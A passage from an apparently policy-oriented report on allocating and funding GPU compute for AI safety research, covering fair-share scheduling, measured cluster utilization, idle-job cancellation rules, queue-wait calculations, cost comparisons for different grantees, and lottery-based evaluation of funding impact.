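Charging real money doesn't necessarily prevent waste. Marlowe charges so little that leaving 16 GPUs idle over a 48-hour weekend costs a lab about $230, compared with about $3,060 at Lambda. A price high enough to stop that would also shut out the researchers that a free safety cluster exists to help. South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* charges half as much per unit for bulk research as for standard use, which makes sense for recovering costs but doesn't discourage heavy use.

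The operator could auction GPU time by giving each project 1,000 tokens every four months and selling weekly blocks of 16 GPUs to the highest bidders. A team with a deadline could spend all its tokens on one week, while a team that can wait could win several low-demand weeks with fewer tokens each. Because bids are in tokens, rich labs couldn't use their money to outbid poor ones.

The drawbacks of an auction are mostly practical. New users won't know how much to bid for a week, so they will bid too much or never win. Teams could save tokens for the same two weeks before a conference, and then only those with the most saved could win. The operator also has to decide how many tokens each project gets, which takes the same judgment as setting fair-share allocations. For 20 projects, an auction is probably more trouble than a shared calendar and a monthly meeting.

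### Favors from staff

CAIS staff can move a job up the queue, schedule a run longer than 48 hours or let a lead researcher add more collaborators, case by case. A cluster needs some of this flexibility because a formula can't account for a reviewer who wants an extra experiment by Friday, or a large job held up for ten days by a scheduling quirk.

The researchers who benefit most from manual priority changes will be those who know they can ask for them and those who know the staff, such as CAIS's own researchers. CAIS warns that Slurm alone may set priorities around conference deadlines, which limits favors when they would do the most harm.

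A committee doesn't remove the problem. Harvard's committee, for example, makes final decisions and can choose whether to explain them. With little effort, operators can instead publish a log of every exception, with the project, the GPU-hours and the reason, and limit exceptions to a fixed share of the cluster. Five percent of 256 A100s is about 112,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for two of the larger fine-tuning studies.

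Harvard lets its professors contribute $300,000 or more to the cluster and raises their fair share in proportion, but contributors can't jump the queue. The Kempner Institute considers outside money only if it doesn't restrict who uses the equipment or what for. A safety funder could therefore pay for GPUs there and raise one professor's share, but it couldn't reserve the GPUs for safety research.

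### Setting each project's share

Giving every project an equal share can push larger projects to the back of the queue for using compute the operator had approved. In the earlier example of a new cluster, 20 studies together need 85,500 GPU-hours a year, and equal shares would entitle each to 5%. One of the larger fine-tuning studies needs 15.8% of the hours, so if it used them as planned, its fair-share factor would average about 0.11, compared with about 0.80 for a smaller fine-tuning study.

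The operator can fix this by setting each project's share in proportion to its approved GPU-hours. Every project that keeps to its plan then has a factor of about 0.5. The operator should assign shares to research groups, combining all of each group's projects, because otherwise a professor could gain priority by splitting one project into two accounts with padded budgets.

Applicants will still have a reason to overestimate the GPU time they need. Timing tests in the proposal make that harder, and a review every four months lets the operator compare the estimate with the logs. A team that asked for 13,500 GPU-hours and has used 2,000 by the second review should lose part of its share to another team in the queue, unless it can explain why.

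## Keeping a shared cluster busy

Slurm can assign almost every GPU in a cluster while most of the chips do very little work. If the 64 H100s in the earlier purchase example are allocated 90% of the time, and GPU activity during those hours averages 40%, the cluster does 36% of the work it could (0.9 × 0.4), or about 202,000 full-speed GPU-hours a year out of 560,640. Unassigned hours account for 10 percentage points of the loss and low activity for 54.

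At 2026 hardware prices, the nonprofit pays $2.45 for each assigned hour but $6.13 for each hour of full-speed work. Raising activity from 40% to 60% would add as much computing as 32 more H100s, which would cost about $1.7 million. Low activity doesn't change the break-even calculation, because the same code would waste rented GPUs too.

Many operators can't see this loss. Slurm records that a job had a GPU but not whether the job used it. The usual command for checking, nvidia-smi, gives the share of time any program was running on the GPU. An A100 has 108 groups of processing units, and Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job using only one of them can show up as 100% busy. They wrote a free tool that counts how many groups are working and uses less than 1% of one processor core on each server.

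### Measured figures

Supercomputing centers assign nearly all the hours on large public machines. Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 2,240 A100s, reached 94.7% utilization in 2024 (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, 2025). Utilization here normally means the share of hours assigned to jobs.

University and research clusters come in somewhat lower:

- Columbia's two main clusters averaged 91.0% and 88.8% between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Columbia University's *Shared Research Computing Policy Advisory Committee (SRCPAC) Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Both mix ordinary processors with GPUs, so the GPU figure could be quite different.
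- A climate research machine with about 82 four-GPU servers had 84% of them assigned in the week to August 3, 2026, according to UCAR (2026), the consortium that runs it.
- University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Utilization* gives 77.7% of available GPU-hours for the year so far. The page is undated, and the institute's summary page, University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *DSI Cluster Impact*, had no data in July 2026, so this figure is provisional.

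No safety cluster appears to publish its allocation rate, so funders who want it will have to ask. The Center for AI Safety reports its cluster's hardware, users and papers, but not the share of hours that researchers used.

GPU activity is much lower than GPU allocation wherever researchers have measured both. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of jobs on Polaris in 2024 used their GPUs for half of their running time or less. This figure counts jobs rather than GPU-hours, so the largest runs may have kept their GPUs busier. But it relies on an nvidia-smi-style measure, which is generous, and a typical job drew only a quarter of its GPUs' maximum power.

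The table shows GPU activity on four academic systems. The measurements come from Sheinberg's study of Princeton; *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026); *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers the Delta supercomputer in Illinois; and *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Sample | GPU activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 A100s, ten days in fall 2024 | 29% |
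| Wang and colleagues | 219 GPUs at one university, one week | 19.8% |
| *Story of Two GPUs* | Delta's A100s | 51% |
| *Story of Two GPUs* | Delta's newly installed H100s | 20% |
| Lei and colleagues | 756 GPUs, February 4 to March 7, 2026 | 61% |

The 61% is the most recent figure, but it isn't comparable with the 29%. Lei and colleagues looked only at jobs of two hours or more, and treated a GPU as active if any of several signals rose above a low threshold. The GPU had no program loaded for 24% of the assigned time, and for another 15% it had a program loaded but was doing almost nothing.

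Demand for a cluster can be high even when its activity is low. On the cluster Wang and colleagues studied, short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than most of them ran. Giving each researcher a separate machine probably wouldn't help. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts average use of such machines below 30%, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

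### Why GPUs sit idle

Conference deadlines probably create rushes and slack periods, but there is little direct evidence. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) plots an MIT cluster's monthly power use against the number of conference deadlines, but describes the analysis as preliminary and claims no definite link. There is better evidence for a daily cycle. On Wang's cluster, researchers submitted most jobs between 10 a.m. and noon or between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. Research groups used up their fixed quotas in bursts, leaving GPUs idle between bursts.

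Interactive sessions waste GPUs because people spend most of a session reading and editing code. The best figures date from summer 2021. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs from Adobe's AI platform, where users kept GPUs reserved for as long as a notebook stayed open. Those GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them went unused for the entire session. Half of the training tasks took two minutes or less.

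Other jobs reserve more hardware than they use. At Princeton, about three-quarters of single-GPU jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. Polaris assigns whole four-GPU servers, and about 70% of its jobs needed no more memory than one GPU has. Safety researchers who load large models would probably fill more of the memory but may still leave the processors idle between questions.

GPUs also sit idle while they wait for data. Lei and colleagues recorded 4.6 million stalls of at least five seconds, with a median of nine seconds. Heavy traffic between the host computer and the GPU came just before 48% of the stalls, and network traffic, which may include reading from storage, came just before another 17%. These are likely causes, but the researchers couldn't confirm them because they couldn't see the users' code. The slow file system at CAIS was a severe case of the same problem. Fast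 storage doesn't prevent every stall. For example, one 16-GPU job at Princeton was idle for one second in every seven because the network between its servers was full.

Finally, free GPUs scattered across many servers sit idle when only large jobs are waiting. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) was an early study of this problem, based on two months of Microsoft's logs. An operator can start a large job sooner by spreading it over several servers, but it will then run more slowly.

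### Remedies and their costs

Slurm's backfilling runs short jobs in gaps in the schedule at no cost to the operator, but it needs accurate time limits. On Wang's cluster, short jobs made up 62% of submissions but only 11% of GPU-hours, so they can't fill many gaps. Researchers can create more short jobs by cutting long runs into pieces of a few hours that save their progress. Accurate time limits may be easier to get from software than from users, because 78% of users on Wang's cluster repeatedly submitted similar jobs, and software could estimate run times from the earlier ones.

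**An interruptible queue.** Low-priority jobs can use any free GPU, and Slurm stops them when a higher-priority job needs it. A job that saves its progress every hour loses half an hour on average at each interruption, plus perhaps ten minutes to reload. This wastes 8% of the job's time if interruptions come every eight hours, and a third if they come every two. Interruptions are most frequent when researchers are busiest. *GFS* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs that offered interruptible jobs about 41% too much capacity in busy periods and then had to evict many.

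Users may also ignore a queue for interruptible jobs. A computing center in Göttingen, Germany, has started to offer such jobs, but few researchers use them, according to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026). An operator could encourage researchers to use the queue by not counting these jobs against their fair share.

**Splitting a GPU.** NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory. A model with 7 billion weights fits in a 20 GB partition, and an H100 can hold three of those. The partitions have fixed sizes, and the chip can't run a large job until the operator recombines them. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several jobs side by side without fixed partitions. However, the jobs can slow each other down, and one that runs out of memory can disrupt the others. Splitting suits classes, debugging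 and small models, but it would be a poor choice for an experiment that measures speed.

**Automatic shutdown.** Many universities now cancel jobs that leave their GPUs idle:

- The University of Florida ends a job after one hour at 0% use, according to UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*.
- Northeastern emails the user after 15 minutes and cancels after an hour, as Northeastern Research Computing's *IdleBot* explains.
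- Boston University waits two hours. Princeton does too, with a warning after about one, according to Princeton University's *Cancel GPU Jobs*.
- The University of Virginia began cancelling idle jobs in September 2025. UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025) sets limits of about three hours at the start of a job and five hours later on, with two warnings.

These rules take little effort to run, and they catch the worst cases. A sample report from Princeton University's tool, *Job Defense Shield*, shows one user with 308 unused GPU-hours in a week, worth about $1,230 at Lambda's price. But the rules recover little GPU time overall. In Sheinberg's data, jobs of two hours or more that never used their GPU took up 2.3% of assigned time, so a two-hour rule would have saved less than that. Most of the waste was in jobs that used the GPU lightly, which a 0% rule doesn't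 catch.

Rules for keeping a cluster busy are hardest on people with unusual workflows. An interpretability researcher may load a 140 GB model, look at some activations, and think for an hour before the next step. Florida acknowledges that users may have to change how they work, while Virginia exempts interactive sessions and lets others apply for an exemption. Harvard uses Princeton's tool to send weekly emails about inefficient jobs, according to Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Job Defense Shield*. Such emails are a gentler way for a small cluster to start.

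**Lending or reselling spare hours.** If each group has a fixed quota, the simplest way to use idle hours is to lend them to other groups and take them back when the owner returns. Wang and colleagues built a scheduler that combines lending with interruptible jobs and GPU sharing. In simulations on real job logs, it raised GPU activity to about 71%, compared with roughly 55% for the best rival scheduler, and cut the average wait by 46%. Wang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and they tried the scheduler on only 16 real GPUs.

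Published accounts of research clusters reselling hours to outsiders are hard to find. Ten percent of the hours on 64 H100s would bring in at most $133,000 a year at Vast.ai's price of $2.37 per GPU-hour, and probably much less, because the seller would want to reclaim the machines at short notice. The rental contract may also forbid reselling, and strangers' code would run alongside unpublished safety work. The same 56,000 hours would cover about 40 of the smaller fine-tuning studies, so a safety funder should usually offer them to researchers who weren't admitted to the cluster.

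In Lei's data, 15% of long jobs spent more than half their time stalled with a program loaded. An engineer could contact those users and fix their data loading, which may recover more computing time than any automatic rule. This takes staff time, and some users will have finished their project before the engineer reaches them.

### How full a research cluster should be

As a cluster gets close to full, waits grow much faster than use. Jobs arrive unevenly, and a cluster with no spare capacity can't absorb a burst, so a backlog builds up and clears slowly. For jobs that arrive at random and each need one server, the standard formula is:

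average wait = chance that all servers are busy × average job length ÷ (number of servers × share of hours left free)

The table applies it to the 64 H100s as eight servers, with jobs that average eight hours.

| Allocation rate | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 60% | 21 minutes |
| 75% | 1.4 hours |
| 90% | 7 hours |
| 95% | 17 hours |
| 99% | 4 days |

Raising utilization from 90% to 99% gives researchers a tenth more GPU-hours but makes them wait 14 times as long. Real waits would often be longer, because researchers submit jobs at the same times and some jobs need several servers. Larger clusters have shorter waits at the same utilization. With 32 servers, the size of the original CAIS cluster, the average wait at 90% would be about 70 minutes.

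Supercomputing centers often run above 95% utilization, according to Reuther and colleagues. Such high utilization suits Polaris, where standard jobs need at least 40 GPUs and teams plan them well ahead. Exploratory researchers can't plan that far ahead because their next experiment depends on the last result. Reuther and colleagues report that some centers have lowered their utilization targets from 90% or 95%, or exempted certain servers from them.

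For a 64-GPU safety cluster, I would aim for about 75% utilization from ordinary jobs, which is above the 55% needed to break even with Lambda's on-demand price. Compared with 90%, this leaves another 84,000 GPU-hours free each year. Those hours cost about $186,000, or $28 per job, and each job starts more than five hours sooner on average. That price is reasonable if someone is waiting for the result, but not if the job would have run overnight anyway.

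Interruptible jobs can use most of those free hours without delaying anyone much, so total allocation could still reach 90% or more. The operator should report interruptible and non-interruptible jobs separately, because a single figure of 92% could describe a cluster with short waits or one where every experiment waits until the next day.

Interactive users need capacity reserved for them. Reuther and colleagues say that centers can usually serve most of these users with less than 10% of their servers, though some doubt that this is always enough. On an eight-server cluster, reserving even one server takes up 12.5% of the total. That server could serve 24 people at once if it were split into 20 GB partitions.

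## Matching the form of support to the grantee

Many of the projects a safety funder supports don't need a cluster. Funders can find a suitable form of support for most projects by asking six questions in this order.

1. Does the work need a model's weights, or only queries? A team that only needs queries should get an API budget, and only the last question still matters.
2. Is demand steady, or does it come in bursts? With one-year contracts at $2.65 per GPU-hour (May 2026) and Lambda's hourly price of $3.99, a contract is cheaper only if the team uses the server more than 66% of the time.
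3. How soon must the work start? A quick grant can arrive within a week or two, a full NAIRR allocation takes up to 16 weeks, and new servers take four to eight months. Foreign applicants may face another delay. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allows up to 90 days to confirm that an institution outside the US is equivalent to an American charity.
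4. Can the team run its own machines? If nobody on the team has managed a GPU server, the funder should pay for an engineer's time or choose a cluster that comes with staff.
5. Is the team eligible for free compute? This depends on its country, its host institution and whether it can publish what it produces.
6. Would vendor support compromise the findings? A company shouldn't pay for an evaluation of its own models if the funder can afford to.

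The question about free compute comes after the one about timing because a 16-week wait rules it out for urgent work. The vendor question comes last because it affects who should pay, while the others determine what the team needs. A project can also combine options. For example, a lab might use a contract for its everyday work and rent by the hour before a deadline.

### An independent researcher using APIs

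Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the wording of a request changes how often company models mislead the user. They test 2,000 prompts in three wordings each, running every version ten times on five models. At 1,000 tokens per query and the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the 300,000 queries cost $1,500. Pilots and failed runs double that, and a 20% reserve brings the total to $3,600.

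The best package is $3,600 in cash, paid before the work starts. A quick funder such as BlueDot can handle this amount.

Credits are a poor substitute here because the project tests the companies' own models and because applying for small credits takes time. If an application takes half a day, worth about $300 at the engineer's rate used earlier, a $1,000 credit is worth applying for only if the chance of success is above 30%.

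The vendor also decides how long credits last. Anthropic's AI for Science program, which gives Claude credits to scientists and isn't aimed at safety, has typical terms. Anthropic chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion," and WashU (2026) reports that one of its doctoral students received credits for six months. On those terms, a part-time researcher who needs nine months would have to pay for the last three.

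The answer changes if each test is a long task. A 200,000-token task costs $1 to run, so $3,600 buys only 3,600 runs, enough to run 360 tasks twice on each of five models. If that is too few to answer the question, the researcher needs a larger grant or credits from a company whose models aren't under study. If the work needs model weights, $3,600 buys about 900 hours on a single H100 at Runpod's price of $3.99 an hour. That matches the GPU time for the smaller interpretability study but leaves nothing for storage.

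### A six-person nonprofit

Two of the six staff run GPU experiments, using a lot of compute for a few weeks and then very little. The table shows the cost of a year's plan at Lambda's rates, including six months of storage for each study.

| Work in one year | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four smaller fine-tuning studies | 5,400 | $23,400 |
| Two smaller interpretability studies | 1,800 | $10,900 |
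| One larger fine-tuning study | 13,500 | $79,500 |
| Total | 20,700 | $113,800 |

This nonprofit should rent GPUs by the hour. A one-year contract for a single eight-GPU server would cost about $186,000, and the server would be too small for the larger study. Hiring an engineer to run a private cluster would cost more than all the GPU time.

If the nonprofit is in the US, the funder should give it $34,300 now for the smaller studies, plus about $5,000 in case prices rise. The nonprofit then applies to NAIRR for the larger study, and the funder promises to pay up to $79,500 for it if the application fails. With the 58% approval rate estimated earlier, the expected cost, not counting the $5,000 reserve, falls from $113,800 to about $67,700, assuming that a NAIRR award also covers the storage.

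A nonprofit may need the full $113,800 if it is in another country, can't release its deceptive models, or has a deadline within four months. A nonprofit with an AWS credit should spend it on the larger study. A one-year contract makes sense only if the team's use grows to about 46,500 GPU-hours a year, more than twice the use in this plan.

### A university lab with steady demand

This lab uses eight H100s 75% of the time, or 52,560 GPU-hours a year. Its funder should first find out what the university already offers. On Stanford's Marlowe cluster, for example, the 5,000 free hours for new groups would reduce the lab's bill for its first full year to about $14,300. Groups receive these hours in the operating cycle after they join, according to Stanford Data Science's *Free Introductory GPU Hours to Unlock Marlowe’s Potential for Breakthrough Research*. But the lab would need almost five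 times an equal share of the cluster, so Stanford might not approve the full amount.

Other campuses have much less. Syracuse University's *Research Computing Updates* announces 16 H100s for the whole university, with a three-day limit on jobs because demand is high. A lab that ran eight of them continuously would use half the supply.

Where the campus cluster is too small, the choice is between renting a server and buying one. The table gives four-year costs before overhead, based on the earlier 2026 hardware price of about $419,000 per server, 5% a year for repairs, and no value left in the server at the end.

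| Option | Four-year cost |
|---|---|
| Rent by the hour from Lambda | $839,000 |
| One-year contracts, rents stay flat | $743,000 |
| One-year contracts, rents fall 20% a year | $548,000 |
| Buy, and the university houses and maintains the server | $503,000 |
| Buy, and the grant also pays for power, hosting and a quarter of an engineer | $813,000 |

The funder should buy the server if the university promises in writing to provide the space, power and technical staff for four years, because buying is then cheaper even if rents fall by 20% a year. Without that promise, a one-year contract is safer, because even if rents stay flat, buying costs more unless the server can be resold for at least $70,000.

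Renting the same hours from Lambda during a six-month wait for delivery would cost about $105,000, so buying suits a lab that can keep using its old machines until the server arrives. Buying is a bad choice if the lab expects to move to models that don't fit on eight H100s.

### Forty grantees with similar needs

Suppose each of forty teams plans two of the smaller fine-tuning studies and one smaller interpretability study, and eight of the teams also plan the larger fine-tuning study. Together they need 252,000 H100-hours in a year, of which the larger studies account for 108,000. The funder could take one of three approaches:

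- Give every team cash at Lambda's prices, plus 10% overhead.
- Rent four linked servers for a year, hire an engineer for $220,000 and buy extra hours from Lambda once ordinary jobs fill 75% of the cluster.
- Rent two linked servers for the larger studies, pay for half an engineer and give cash for everything else.

| | Cash for all | Four shared servers | Two shared servers plus cash |
|---|---|---|---|
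| Demand as planned | $1.29M | $1.13M | $1.11M |
| Half the planned demand | $0.65M | $0.96M | $0.80M |

The two-server option is the best of the three. It costs about the same as the four-server option if the plans hold, and if they don't, it loses half as much relative to cash. The savings come from sharing the expensive linked machines, while teams with smaller jobs can rent from any seller. The eight larger studies would keep both servers busy for about 281 days, so the funder has to agree on a schedule with those teams before signing.

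A funder can also avoid running a cluster by paying for part of someone else's. The University of Chicago directs its Schmidt Sciences fellows to send jobs to a partition (a section of a cluster with its own queue) called "schmidt-gpu." A safety funder could ask a university to set up a similar partition for the funder's grantees, including those at other institutions.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has biology researchers compete for time on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which Granted AI describes as cloud-based and supplied by CoreWeave. The forty safety teams would use less than 3% of a cluster that size.

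A compute shortage would favor more shared servers, since grantees with cash may find nothing to rent. If half the teams could get NAIRR time, the funder should contract for fewer servers or none. If most teams needed only to query models, it could negotiate API credits for the whole group. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announces such partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, though for science in general rather than AI safety specifically.

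### Letting applicants choose: Schmidt Sciences' 2026 offer

In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, which closed on May 17, Schmidt Sciences let applicants request either money for compute or access to the foundation's computing resources. The call also offered API credits from leading AI companies and help from engineers at the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, a program that Schmidt Sciences supports. Applicants to a smaller Schmidt Sciences pilot program on deceptive models had the same choice, according to a summary of the program, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

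This is broader than what Schmidt Sciences offered a year earlier. Its *AI Safety Science* (2025) call offered awards of up to $500,000, with GPUs provided through the Center for AI Safety and API credits through OpenAI.

It is much less clear what the 2026 machines are or who runs them. Schmidt Sciences promises "cutting edge" GPUs, large-scale storage and fast networking, but its call doesn't give the number of GPUs or name an operator. Two other documents provide clues:

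- Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* offers free compute hours to a different group of researchers. Applicants estimate their needs in terms of a typical H100, and outside compute providers may set some of the conditions.
- Schmidt Sciences' *Solutions Architect, Scientific GPU Compute*, a job ad with a salary of $180,000 to $250,000, is for someone to help grantees start using "Schmidt Sciences compute infrastructure." The adviser would also pass researchers' feedback to internal engineering teams.

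The foundation therefore probably gets at least some of its capacity from outside companies and has its own staff manage access. The Center for AI Safety could still be one of the suppliers, but the 2026 call doesn't mention it.

The humanities call also states that requests for compute "are not assured." If the safety program works the same way, a team that asks for machines instead of money could win a grant and get no GPUs. Applicants should ask which GPUs are available, how many they can use at once and when access ends, and agree on a cash sum to replace the machines if they aren't available.

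Cash also has limits. Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and each later payment depends on progress. A team can therefore sign a one-year GPU contract, but a three-year one would be risky. The money can also buy large equipment, so the lab in the earlier example could ask for its server in the first year, though the university would generally own it. Schmidt Sciences (2026) encourages grantees who buy GPUs or cloud services to consider the seller's energy and water use and human rights record, which small sellers may struggle to document.

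The adviser's job is worth copying. At the middle of the salary range, one adviser for forty grantees would cost about $5,400 per grantee, roughly as much as one of the smaller fine-tuning studies. Good advice could easily save more than that by keeping a team from renting linked servers it doesn't need.

### Judging the result

The simplest measure is the cost per GPU-hour used, which is the funder's total spending, including staff and overhead, divided by the hours that jobs ran. For the forty grantees, cash costs $5.12 per hour used whether or not the teams carry out their plans. The two-server option costs $4.42 if they do and $6.33 if they use half as much as planned. The funder should count credits at the price it paid for them and report their cash value separately. It should also ask for data on GPU activity.

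Measuring waiting time takes at least two figures. One is the time between submitting a job and its start, reported separately for single-server and multi-server jobs. The other is the time from the award to the first result, which can also be measured for grants of cash or credits. Schmidt Sciences wants its adviser to have a record of shortening the second period.

A funder should check how many credits are unspent halfway through their term, while there is still time to move them. A team that has used nothing after three months of a six-month credit may still be hiring, or the vendor may have refused its request for quota. The final balance alone is a poor guide to how much compute a team needed, since teams can use up credits in the last week on runs they don't need.

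The hardest thing to judge is which projects would not have happened without the support. Counts of papers and users don't show this. The CAIS cluster's count of 109 papers would be the same whether the researchers had no other GPUs or could have run their experiments on a university machine. Schmidt Sciences publishes a selection of its awardees' papers, which shows that they produced research but not how much of it depended on the grant. Funders choose strong teams, which publish anyway. Asking grantees afterward, as CAIS did, helps only a little.

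A better method is for the funder to compare the applicants it funded with similar ones it turned down. It first records what each applicant plans to run and what they would do without the award, and hides the second answer from reviewers so that applicants gain nothing by exaggerating. When more applicants deserve support than the budget allows, it chooses by lottery among those the reviewers rated about equally. A year later, it asks both groups which of the planned studies they ran and at what size.

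Suppose 20 teams win awards of $30,000 each in a lottery, and 15 of them run the planned study. If 8 of the 20 teams that lost the draw run theirs anyway, the awards led to about 7 extra studies. The cost is $40,000 per completed study but about $86,000 per extra study, and a funder that counted only papers would see only the lower figure.

The estimate is rough because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the 35-point difference runs from about 6 to 64 points, or between 1 and 13 extra studies. Narrowing it to 15 points either way would take about 73 teams in each group, so a small funder would have to combine several rounds or share results with other funders. Teams that lost the draw may not reply, but paying each of the 20 teams $200 for a short answer would cost only $4,000.

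If a losing team got its GPUs from another foundation, its study still happened, but that foundation had less to spend on other projects. In the comparison, an award to that team appears to make no difference, but it would have freed the other foundation's money for a different project. The funder should therefore ask the losing teams who paid for their compute.

The forty-grantee funder could also use a lottery to compare forms of support. It could draw 16 of the 32 teams that don't need linked servers to receive cash and give the other 16 access to a shared cluster, then compare how soon the teams in each group got their first results and how much of their planned work they finished.
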